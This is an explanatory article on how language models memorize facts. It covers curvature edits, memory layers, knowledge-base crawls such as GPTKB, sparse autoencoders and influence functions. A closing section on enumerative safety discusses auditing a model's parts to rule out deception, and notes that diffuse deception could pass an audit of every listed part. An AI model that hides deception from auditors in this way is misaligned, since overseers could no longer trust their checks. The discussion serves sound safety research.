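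A direct calculation of curvature for billions of weights is impossible in practice, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 as a training method. It works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. Record the vectors that enter the matrix and the error signals that training would send back to its output.
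2. Find a set of input directions v₁, v₂, … and the average squared size μ₁, μ₂, … of the inputs along each. Do the same for the error signals, which gives output directions u₁, u₂, … with sizes λ₁, λ₂, ….
3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions: W = Σ cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ.
4. Estimate the curvature of each component as λᵢμⱼ. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

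Each component is an outer product, like an entry in a hand-built memory, but its two directions come from the whole sample of text and do not belong to any particular fact. Before editing anything, the researchers checked that the ordering was related to memorization. At the MLP in layer 22, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

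The edit changed two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model. The 60% is a share of the total curvature, and because the edit drops the components with the least curvature, it drops at least 40% of the components and probably many more. The method needs no list of passages to forget, but the researchers used 500 memorized passages to choose the layers and the threshold, then tested the result on 500 others.

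### What the edit removed

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave the model the first 64 tokens of a memorized passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether the model could supply the last eight tokens of famous quotations, and ran it on a range of standard benchmarks.

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
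| Reciting famous quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia with the relevant Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Yes-or-no questions on a supplied passage (BoolQ) | 86.3% | 85.4% | 99% |
| Spotting formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% | 96% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

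On the highlighted benchmarks, the edited model's accuracy was 74% to 86% of the original model's on facts from memory, 93% to 99% on questions with a source supplied, and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, so each token took about a quarter of a bit more to encode.

Recitation can be suppressed without losing this many facts. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, learns from examples of memorized text which weights to switch off. It cut recitation of training passages to 6% and left the TriviaQA score at 76.6%. But its examples were all one kind of text, and the model still recited 60% of the quotations. The curvature edit works on memorized text that nobody has identified, but it also removes some facts.

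Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by a few points at most for a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives. (The researchers ranked the relations by a rough proxy for frequency, measured on an earlier OLMo model.) This pattern follows from the averaging, since a fact that many documents use adds to the average curvature just as a grammatical rule does. The method therefore sorts weights by how widely the model uses them, which groups rare facts, but not common ones, with memorized passages.

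Most of the facts survived, and the edit probably could not have removed them all. It changed three late layers, but studies of other models have found that much of the loading of facts happens in early and middle layers. Late layers may also help turn a retrieved fact into an answer, so some of the lost accuracy may come from facts that are still in the weights but that the model can no longer give as answers.

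The edited model may also retain some of the recited text. When the researchers varied the position at which a prompt started, it reproduced an average of 13 tokens of a passage, up from about 7. The researchers do not claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

### Why arithmetic fell with the facts

Accuracy fell more on arithmetic than on factual recall. Besides the drop on word problems, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects in a list. On a set of hard exam questions, accuracy fell by a third in mathematics and stayed level in computer science.

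In one word problem, the edit damaged only the final addition. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model worked out 80 and 160 correctly, in the same words as the original model, but then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A 7-billion-parameter model may have memorized many sums as separate facts, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. They cite evidence for both. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each covering some range of numbers. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that models represent numbers in a way that lets them add with trigonometry, which is much closer to a general method.

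Weights can have low average curvature whether they store particular sums or carry out a general rule for addition. A trained network can hold a complete rule for addition, as the contest for tiny adders showed. If few tokens in the sample text are the results of sums, the weights that carry out such a rule have low average curvature and the edit removes them. A drop in arithmetic accuracy alongside fact recall is therefore poor evidence that the model had stored its arithmetic as facts. Repeating the curvature calculation on text full of sums would help distinguish the two cases. Weights that carry out a shared method should then rise in the ordering, while weights that each hold a few particular sums should stay low.

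### Memorized errors built on a rule

Another experiment seems to show that memorization and reasoning can't be separated. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. The model could learn the wrong answers only by memorizing them, because every digit differed from the correct one.

The models first learned to add. After 4,000 training steps they gave the right answer to nearly all the sums, including those whose training labels were wrong. They started to learn the wrong labels only after about 5,000 steps. By the end they reproduced the wrong labels almost perfectly and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

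Du and colleagues then looked at what the trained network computes for a sum with a wrong label. After the third of its four layers, its internal state pointed to the correct first digit about half the time and to the memorized one about 10% of the time. After the last layer, it pointed to the memorized digit nearly every time. The model still computed much of the right answer, then replaced it with the memorized one in the last layer.

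The mechanism was visible in single neurons. For 3536 + 4028, the training label was 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error was normally active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorization it kept roughly the same pattern, but its activity for 3536 + 4028 dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. The researchers call such exceptions outlier heuristics.

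The researchers found a similar dependence in questions that need two steps, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then that Drew has a crush on Helen. When the researchers erased the information about Drew from the model's internal state, it got worse at producing wrong answers memorized from incorrect training labels, even though it could have memorized those answers without using Drew. The drop was larger for correct answers to new questions. The circuits for correct answers to new questions also appeared to be mostly contained in the circuits for memorized errors.

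The models reused the rule even though they had enough space to store the wrong sums without it. The 2,000 sums contain about 12 bits each, or 25,000 bits in all, and a standard transformer of this size has about 3 million parameters.

These findings are compatible with the curvature edit. Du and colleagues compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, while Merullo and colleagues separated components inside the matrices of a single layer. Two computations can share an MLP layer and still depend on different weights inside it. Du and colleagues also found that the memorizing circuit contains the general one, but not the reverse. If the memorizing circuit is the general one plus some additions, removing the additions should leave the general one intact. They tested something close to this by restoring the MLP activations from before the model had memorized the errors. The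 model then lost most of its memorized answers and solved the new sums with 100% accuracy.

On this evidence, a model can lose memorized answers and keep its rule, but damage to the rule also damages the memorized answers. A stored answer of this kind can't be extracted and used without the rest of the network.

It is uncertain how far this extends to ordinary facts. A wrong sum, like an irregular plural, is an exception to a rule the model has already learned, but no rule determines a person's birthday, so the model has no answer to compute first and then override. The models were also small, although a network with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained from scratch on the same additions, went through the same two stages.

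Distinguishing reasoning questions from factual ones inside a model is much easier than showing that the model answers them with different weights. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gave Qwen3-0.6B 200 reasoning problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. A single direction in the model's activations separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier given only the words of the prompts reached 96%, so the direction may mostly reflect vocabulary. In a version of the model trained further by reinforcement learning, the separating direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 to the original.

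### Tables inside the network

If training mixes facts with everything else in a network, a designer can add a separate table and see what training stores in it. A *memory layer* is such a table. It holds a list of keys and values, like the hand-built memories, but training sets the entries. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) made large tables practical by splitting each key into two halves. A table with about a million rows then needs only 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves, so the network compares its query with 2,048 half-keys instead of a million whole keys.

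In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues replaced three of a transformer's MLP layers with lookups in one shared table. At each token position, the network finds the rows whose keys best match the current vector and adds up their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Each lookup uses only a few rows, so a bigger table adds almost no computation.

On factual questions (TriviaQA), a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 32.6 without a table and 62.1 with a table of 64 million rows, close to the 64.0 of Llama 2 7B, which had trained on twice as much text with ten times the computation. The table also raised scores from 13.9 to 20.5 on questions that require combining two facts (HotpotQA), and from 72.7 to 77.3 on questions about everyday physical situations (PIQA).

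This design saves computation but not space. The model with the table has 139 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as Llama 2 7B, and scores slightly lower on trivia.

A table also can't take over everything the MLP layers do. When six layers shared the table instead of three, the model was worse at predicting both ordinary text and trivia answers, because each added lookup replaced a dense layer. Berges and colleagues conclude that the network needs both lookups and dense layers.

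Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, uses a simpler lookup. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary transformer spends several early layers working out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one particular person. Engram instead uses a fixed formula to turn the last two or three tokens into row numbers, then fetches the vectors stored in those rows. A gate scales the vectors down if they don't fit the current context, for example because two different phrases share a row. The network does this at two of its 30 layers.

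The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary memory. Adding a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed a model by less than 3%.

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model. Both had 26.7 billion parameters and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for Engram's 5.7-billion-parameter table, they cut the number of experts per layer from 72 to 55. The table below sets their results beside those of Berges and colleagues for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, with and without 64 billion extra memory parameters.

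| Test | Mixture of experts | Engram, same size | Dense 8B model | 8B model with memory layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 63.6 | 68.2 |
| Facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | – | – |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| Everyday physical situations (PIQA) | 71.9 | 73.5 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| Varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 50.9 | 55.9 | – | – |
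| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 58.4 | 60.6 | – | – |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 31.7 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 46.6 | 48.2 | 44.2 | 42.2 |

At equal size, Engram's table improved performance on reasoning puzzles far more than on trivia. The researchers think this is because recognizing names and stock phrases by lookup frees the early layers for other work. As evidence, the internal state at Engram's layer 5 most resembled the comparison model's at about layer 12. Their explanation also fits how unmodified models seem to build a vector for a whole name before they retrieve facts about it. A table whose rows depend on two or three tokens is well suited to building that vector, but less suited to storing a fact about a particular pairing of subject and relation.

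Memory layers gave a bigger advantage on trivia at similar size. A 1.3-billion-parameter base model with about 2 billion parameters added in memory layers scored 42.9 on TriviaQA, while a slightly larger mixture of experts scored 31.5. The mixture of experts was a weak baseline, though, because the base model alone scored 32.6 with far fewer parameters.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in a trained Engram model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer. They conclude that the table is the model's primary store of factual knowledge.

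The drop shows how much the trained model depends on its table, but it is weaker evidence about where the facts are stored. If the test used the 26.7-billion-parameter model, keeping 29% of its score means a TriviaQA score of about 15. A 4-billion-parameter model with no table scored 33 in the same study. The rest of the Engram network has about 21 billion parameters and could surely hold more facts than a score of 15 reflects, so it probably still holds many that it can't retrieve once it no longer recognizes the names. The test also puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, so the researchers concentrated on facts and reading comprehension. The result leaves open how well the network would reason without its table.

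In models of about 10 billion parameters, prediction was best when the table held roughly a fifth of the parameters that are idle on any one token. Making the table much larger by taking parameters from the experts made the model worse.

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) focuses on rare knowledge. A small model, called the anchor, works with a bank of extra parameters arranged in four levels, which contain 16, 256, 4,096 and 65,536 blocks. For each text, the model fetches one block from each level. If every block held a million parameters, it would fetch 4 million from a bank of about 70 billion.

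The levels are meant to sort knowledge by how common it is. A block at level 4 is active 65,536 times less often than the anchor, so it receives few updates, and these come from similar texts. A rare fact stored there is less likely to be overwritten than at level 1, where common facts dominate the updates. Overwriting was the main problem when Zucchet and colleagues taught an already trained model about new people. Performance improved each time the bank was enlarged, which fits the idea that the extra space stores rare facts, but this result doesn't separate the gain in facts from any gain in reasoning.

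### Leaving facts to a database

In all these designs, training determines what goes into the table. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), the designers choose instead. They used GPT-4o to mark facts about particular people, places and other entities in sample text, then trained a small model on those annotations to mark the rest of the corpus. The facts go into an external database, and the language model learns not to store them in its weights.

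The limited-memory models had lower perplexity during training than standard models. They were also markedly more precise on factual tests and did no worse on tests of language understanding. A fact retrieved from the database adds almost nothing to the model's prediction error, so part of the drop in perplexity may come from information the database supplies.

A later version, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), replaces fixed lookups with vector queries and trains the model to copy what the knowledge base returns. (This is Yair Feldman, not the Feldman who proved that learners must memorize rare examples.) Its 360-million-parameter model had lower perplexity than models trained on 40 times as much text. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

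At 2 bits per parameter, 360 million parameters could hold about 90 megabytes, so the small model could not have matched these scores from its weights alone. Its success shows that a small network can learn to look up facts and use them, as expected from Houliston and colleagues' proof.

### How many facts reasoning needs

None of these projects produced a core without facts. The edited OLMo model still answered most of the trivia questions it had answered before, and Engram without its table kept at least 29% of its factual scores. Engram's table also holds more than facts, since its gate opens for ordinary phrases such as "By the way". The limited-memory models come closest because their designers chose what to leave out, but the designers removed facts about particular entities and kept the general knowledge that a reader needs to understand a sentence.

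The amount of factual knowledge that reasoning requires depends largely on whether the problem supplies its own premises. The sheep problem names three cities, but the solver only needs to know how many sheep each has and what "four times as many" means. Logic puzzles are similar, and the edited OLMo model kept nearly all its accuracy on them while losing 14% to 26% of its accuracy on facts from memory. In Engram, factual recall fell much more, but reading comprehension was only partly impaired.

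Stored facts can matter more when a problem doesn't state its premises. As Berges and colleagues enlarged their table, HotpotQA scores rose along with trivia scores, as one would expect if models often failed because they lacked one of the two facts a question required. On exam questions, the edited OLMo model did as well as before in psychology and computer science but dropped from 34.5% to 30.1% in health and from 16.3% to 12.0% in chemistry. Lost arithmetic ability could explain much of the drop in chemistry, but lost specialist knowledge is the more likely cause in health.

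These tests mostly measure the loss of rare facts. The curvature edit is designed to spare common facts, and moving entity facts to a database leaves much ordinary knowledge in the weights. Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to train smaller models that specialize in reasoning. Their results support leaving out the names of chief executives and memorized passages, but a model also has to know that sheep can be counted and that a mentor is a person. None of these studies removed that kind of knowledge and tested the reasoning that remained.

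## Attempts to list what a model knows

The designers of limited-memory models could leave facts out because another model had marked those facts in the training text. Nobody has a comparable list of the facts an ordinary language model knows. Researchers have tried to make one by asking a model for everything it knows, by cataloguing the features in its activations, and by searching its training text.

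### Asking a model for everything

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built the first very large list, GPTKB, from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their program started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and requested every fact about him from the model as triples. A second prompt had the model pick out the values that named particular things, such as MIT, rather than dates, numbers or descriptions. The program then requested every fact about each new name. It got from Bush to MIT in one step, to Alan Turing in two and to Kyoto in three. After ten rounds it had queried 5.8 million names and received facts for half of them.

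The same group later repeated the crawl with stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1.

| Version | Model | Entities | Triples | Time | Cost | Triples judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 101 million | 27 hours | $3,500 | 31% |
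| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million | 18 days | $14,000 | 75% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 38 million | 70 days | $7,000 | 94.5% |

Multiplying the number of triples by the share judged true gives about 31 million, 75 million and 36 million true triples. GPT-5.1 has almost certainly memorized more facts than GPT-4.1, so the length of a list depends more on how researchers ran the crawl than on how many facts the model has memorized.

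The accuracy figures aren't fully comparable either. For the first version, a language model compared 1,000 triples with web search results and judged 31% supported, 61% plausible and 7% false. The group later estimated that more than 60% of the triples were hallucinations, which would include most of the plausible ones. For GPTKB 2.0, people checked 200 triples with a short description of each subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that a language model judged 92.8% of a larger sample true with these descriptions and 80% without them. The list has 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law", and nobody can check a fact about one of them without knowing which university it belongs to.

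*Mining the Mind* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analyses the GPT-4.1 list. The list is 75% accurate, well below the 90% that GPT-4.1 scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Accuracy stayed about the same as the crawl moved away from Bush, even though fewer and fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata. Of 50 triples that the researchers could not verify, 32 had a real subject with the wrong value, usually one that belonged to a related subject.

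Saeed and Razniewski (2026) extended the method from triples to whole encyclopedia articles. In *LLMpedia*, they generated about 1.3 million articles with three models and checked a sample of the claims. Of GPT-5-mini's claims about subjects Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4%, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. Some of the unsettled claims could be errors, although *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which presents the public website, describes the main failure as silence instead of error.

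### Repeated, reversed and duplicated facts

A crawl records one answer to each question, but the model may answer differently next time. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It gave about 21 facts in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32. Together, the 52 shorter answers contained 79 distinct triples, though some were only rewordings of others. A single short answer therefore left out nearly three-quarters of the triples the model could give in that format.

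The lists are also inconsistent about facts that run both ways. When the GPT-4.1 list gives a person's spouse, it includes the same marriage under the spouse's name only 16% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing reverse facts. It gave the right name for 9%, no answer for 13% and a wrong name for the rest. A crawl may therefore list a fact in one direction that the model can't give in the other. Other models have similar trouble with reversed questions.

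Duplicates inflate the length of these lists. The first GPTKB has separate entries for "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe". It gives the river's length as 1,094 km in three statements and 1,091 km in two. Ghosh and colleagues found that at least 2% of the subjects in the GPT-4.1 list were rewordings of other subjects, counting only those the model had linked as aliases.

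The true share is probably much larger. The program that built GPTKB 2.0 compared each new name with similar entries already on the list. The model then decided whether the name was new, using the triple in which it had appeared and descriptions of the candidates. This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. The check also separated things that share a name, such as the city of Munich and the film *Munich*. In a hand-checked sample, 9% of the merges between different names were wrong.

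The checking explains much of the difference in speed, because the program can't compare two new names with each other if it processes them at the same time.

### Why the list has no known end

A trained model can store only a finite number of bits, so a list of its stored facts must be finite, but prompting doesn't reveal how long that list is. The crawls of general knowledge ended because the researchers stopped them, and *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) says there is no estimate of how long a complete run would take.

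They tested smaller crawls restricted to one topic. With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten English runs on ancient Babylon finished in about three hours each and produced an average of 1,670 entities and 11,700 triples. Runs on the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and on a German stock index also finished. But the Babylon crawls in Italian, German and French were still running after four days, because the model kept producing slightly different names for things already on the list, such as "the government of Elam" and "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

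Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 didn't finish in English either. After four days, Llama had listed 440,000 entities, most of them probably invented. Teuken got stuck on a king's name and kept adding the syllable "mu" to it, and each longer version counted as a new entity.

A crawl therefore ends only if the model reliably returns an empty list for names it has no memorized facts about. If it returns made-up facts instead, they introduce new names to ask about, which lead to more made-up facts. Giordano and Razniewski point out that one subtopic where this happens is enough to keep a general crawl running forever.

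Models can also produce an unlimited number of true statements. GPTKB 2.0 has a relation called "distanceToDresden", with 75 km as the value for Chemnitz. A model that can estimate distances from what it knows about where towns are could state the distance between every pair of them without storing each distance as a separate fact. A list of what the model can say about towns would then be much longer than a description of what it has stored, just as a table of sums is longer than the method for adding.

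Even a crawl that finishes is incomplete. Two runs on Babylon with identical settings shared about half their entities. If each run drew its entities at random from a fixed pool, the pool would hold about 3,400, or twice what one run finds. This estimate is rough, because runs agree more on popular entities than on obscure ones, which makes it too low, while rewordings and invented entities make it too high. Runs differ partly because one may never reach an entity's parent, and partly because the model sometimes leaves something out. For example, only two of the ten runs gave any facts about the mythical Celestial Bull.

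Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only what appears in at least three of ten runs. This makes the list more stable but removes the rare facts first.

### Cataloguing features

A crawl depends on what a model outputs. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by working on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it. If the list were long enough, it might serve as a catalog of every person, place and idea that the model represents.

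In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To see how complete the largest autoencoder was, the researchers searched it for features representing the boroughs of London. Claude could name all the boroughs, and dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature.

Coverage depended on how often a concept appeared in the text used to train the autoencoder. In several categories, including chemical elements and cities, a concept had about an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared once in every N tokens, where N is the number of features that ever became active. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million such features. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion active features.

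An autoencoder of that size would be far larger than most models. Each feature needs two vectors as long as the activation vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. A billion features would therefore take about 8 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as Llama has. The catalog would grow in proportion to the rarity of its entries, and most of what a model memorizes is rare.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, distinguishes how often a feature's label fits the text when the feature is active from how likely an autoencoder is to have a feature for a concept that matters. An autoencoder's features can have accurate labels even if most of the concepts that matter have no feature. The London test addressed the likelihood of having a feature, for one small category.

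Later work found that the contents of a catalog also depend on how researchers make it. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes and found that some features in the larger ones captured things the smaller ones missed, while others only divided the smaller ones' features more finely. They could also break features into parts, such as splitting one for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It is therefore unclear whether a full catalog would count Einstein as one entry or as a combination of three.

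Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith tried to recover rare features by training autoencoders on text from one narrow subject. This makes the subject's concepts more common in the training data, so a smaller autoencoder can represent them. But someone has to choose the subject first, and covering everything a model knows would take many subjects.

Even a complete catalog would list subjects and properties, not facts. A feature for the borough of Camden shows that the model represents Camden, but its label doesn't give the population the model would state. The single neurons that Yona and colleagues found for popular entities have the same limitation. Reading the facts would require tracing what each feature does to the model's output. One small pilot on Qwen2.5-1.5B tried to extract facts from autoencoder features. The result looked like a clear success at first, but the advantage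 over a random baseline disappeared when the researchers gave the baseline an equally wide search.

### Searching the training text

A model can learn an arbitrary fact only if its training text contains that fact, so researchers can also look for the source of an answer in the text. One tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how much more or less probable an answer would become if training had given one document slightly more weight. The calculation uses two lists of numbers, each with one entry per parameter. One, g_d, is the change to the weights that would make the document more probable, and the other, g_a, is the change that would make the answer more probable. The estimate is

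influence ≈ g_aᵀ H⁻¹ g_d,

where H is the curvature of the training loss. Dividing by the curvature reduces the effect of directions in which the loss rises steeply, because training can't move the weights far in those directions. The influence is large if learning the document pushes the weights towards the answer.

Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of H related to the one Merullo and colleagues used. They found that a document's influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of its key phrases. Training text that states a fact in one direction therefore does little to teach it in the other, which fits the lopsided spouse entries in the crawls.

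In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text for the passages that most influenced its answers. Ordinary keyword search was better than influence at finding passages that state the relevant fact. Many of the most influential passages did state it, but others only made the right kind of answer more likely, for example by repeating a common name or showing how people usually complete such a sentence. Influence can therefore help show whether a model recalled a fact or relied on cues, as in Saynova and colleagues' tests.

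Laura Ruis and colleagues found a related difference between facts and reasoning in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models drew on a different set of training documents for each factual question, and the answer often appeared in those documents. For arithmetic and similar problems, the same documents influenced many questions of one type, and the answers hardly ever appeared in them. One would expect this if the models stored facts separately but used shared methods across problems. The researchers found the pattern without interpreting any weights.

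Exact search takes much less computation once the text has an index. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, typically within seconds. The index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that document, and the search misses documents that state the same fact in other words.

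The training text contains far more than a model can store, so a list of every statement in it would consist mostly of things the model never memorized. The frequency of a fact in the text helps narrow the list. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, and found that models did better on questions with more such documents. But the counts show only how likely a model is to have stored a given fact.

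Tracing is also impossible for most commercial models. Ghosh and colleagues could not estimate how much of GPT-4.1's training text the model had retained, because OpenAI has not released that text.

### Completeness, faithfulness and cost

| Method | Completeness | Faithfulness to the model's answers | Cost and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted crawl | Misses whatever the model doesn't volunteer, and anything that isn't a triple about a named entity | High for the question asked, but other wordings or a second run may give different answers | $3,500 to $14,000 for a partial list; needs only the ability to ask questions |
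| Feature catalog | Misses rare concepts unless the catalog is enormous | Low, because it names subjects without giving the values | Grows with the rarity of the concepts; needs the model's activations |
| Training text | Covers nearly everything the model could have learned, most of which it didn't store | Low without a follow-up question to the model | Seconds for an exact search, but influence needs a calculation for every document; needs the training text |

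Of the three methods, only crawls produce a list of facts directly. *Epistemic Twins* (2026), a paper from the same group, argues that benchmarks and mechanistic interpretability can find only what researchers think to look for, while a crawl can find subjects that nobody had in mind. For example, the first GPTKB contained 24,000 statements about people's hobbies, a relation that Wikidata doesn't have.

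A crawl follows only named entities, and it can't include facts that a model has stored but fails to retrieve, which Calderon and colleagues found to be common among obscure facts. Partly for this reason, Hu and colleagues call their count a lower bound. If GPT-4o-mini has 8 billion parameters, as press reports estimated, it has 79 parameters for each triple on the first list. At 2 bits per parameter, these could hold 158 bits, about 20 times as much as an average attribute in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. So the list probably accounts for a small part of what the model stores, even if every triple on it is a stored fact.

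Cost limits crawls of larger models. Hu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a crawl of GPT-4o in proportion to its size would cost about $825,000. A sample is much cheaper and is enough for comparing models. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) ask each model for everything it knows about 10,000 chosen entities and check its statements against a collection of reference texts. This measures what a model states about those entities, but not how many others it knows.

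If a model's training text is public, researchers could estimate how many facts the model can recall without listing them all. They could draw facts at random from the text, record how often each one appears, and question the model about them. For each frequency, they would multiply the share of correct answers by the number of facts that appear that often, then add up the results. The hardest part would be counting distinct facts in trillions of tokens, because the same fact appears in many wordings and the same name can refer to hundreds of different things.

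## Whether an explanation of a model must include its facts

Nobody can yet list everything a language model has memorized, and interpretability researchers disagree about whether they need to, partly because they want explanations for different purposes. Some want to check every part of a model for danger, including its stored facts. Others would settle for knowing how a model finds and uses its facts, or how training put them there.

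### How long the list would be

A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2.5, could hold 250 gigabytes of facts at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for invented biographies, or 450 gigabytes at the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured for random strings. If each fact takes 50 bits, including some to identify an obscure subject as well as those for the value, the model holds at most 40 to 72 billion facts. At 8 bits each, the average for an attribute in the biographies, the maximum is 250 to 450 billion. A deployed model probably holds fewer.

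A person reading one fact per second without a break would take about 1,300 years to read 40 billion. Software could read them much faster, and the price might not be prohibitive. The crawl of GPT-4.1 collected 100 million triples for $14,000, so 40 billion at the same rate would cost $5.6 million. But no crawl extracts everything from a model, and someone would also have to judge the results. If a screening program wrongly flagged one harmless fact in a million, people would have 40,000 false alarms to check.

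### Checking every part for danger

Enumerative safety is the proposal to describe every part of a network and check that each part looks safe. Anthropic researchers suggested in 2022, in their work on superposition, that a complete list of a model's features might help show that the model will never deliberately deceive anyone. Tests of a model's behaviour can reveal deception but can't rule it out, because nobody can test every input. Checking every part might rule it out, if the list of parts is complete.

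Anthropic's proposal for enumerative safety concerned features. A feature for a chemical doesn't show what the model would output about that chemical, so a strict version of enumerative safety has to cover facts too. A single fact could matter, such as the missing step in a recipe for a poison. An audit that covered 99.999% of 40 billion facts would leave 400,000 unchecked.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had published a long critique of interpretability research, criticized the proposal in a public debate with the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq. In the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), he calls it very poorly specified and says that similar attempts on vision models didn't quite work. He later added that an Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders had changed his mind a little. He also points out that deception could be diffuse, with no single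 part of the model being deceptive. An auditor could then approve every item on a complete list and still pass a dangerous model.

Existing lists of features are also far from complete. Researchers measure the gap by replacing a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimates that this usually leaves a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. The best result he knew of was a tenth, for an autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. These are rough extrapolations from how loss falls with more training.

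Published scores often look much better than this because they compare the autoencoder with a model whose activations have been erased. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the autoencoder in place and to 13 with the activations erased. The autoencoder has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, although a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe drop in quality for a language model. Some of the lost information is probably about rare concepts, since autoencoders tend to have no features for them, and an auditor looking for one dangerous entry would most want to see that information.

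### Leaving the lookup closed

In Fact Finding, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia recalls which sport an athlete plays. They concluded that researchers can leave the lookup unexplained. They suggest treating the early layers like the embedding table, where nobody looks for an algorithm. Researchers could then study what a later layer can read from the vector for "Michael Jordan" without asking how the early layers computed it.

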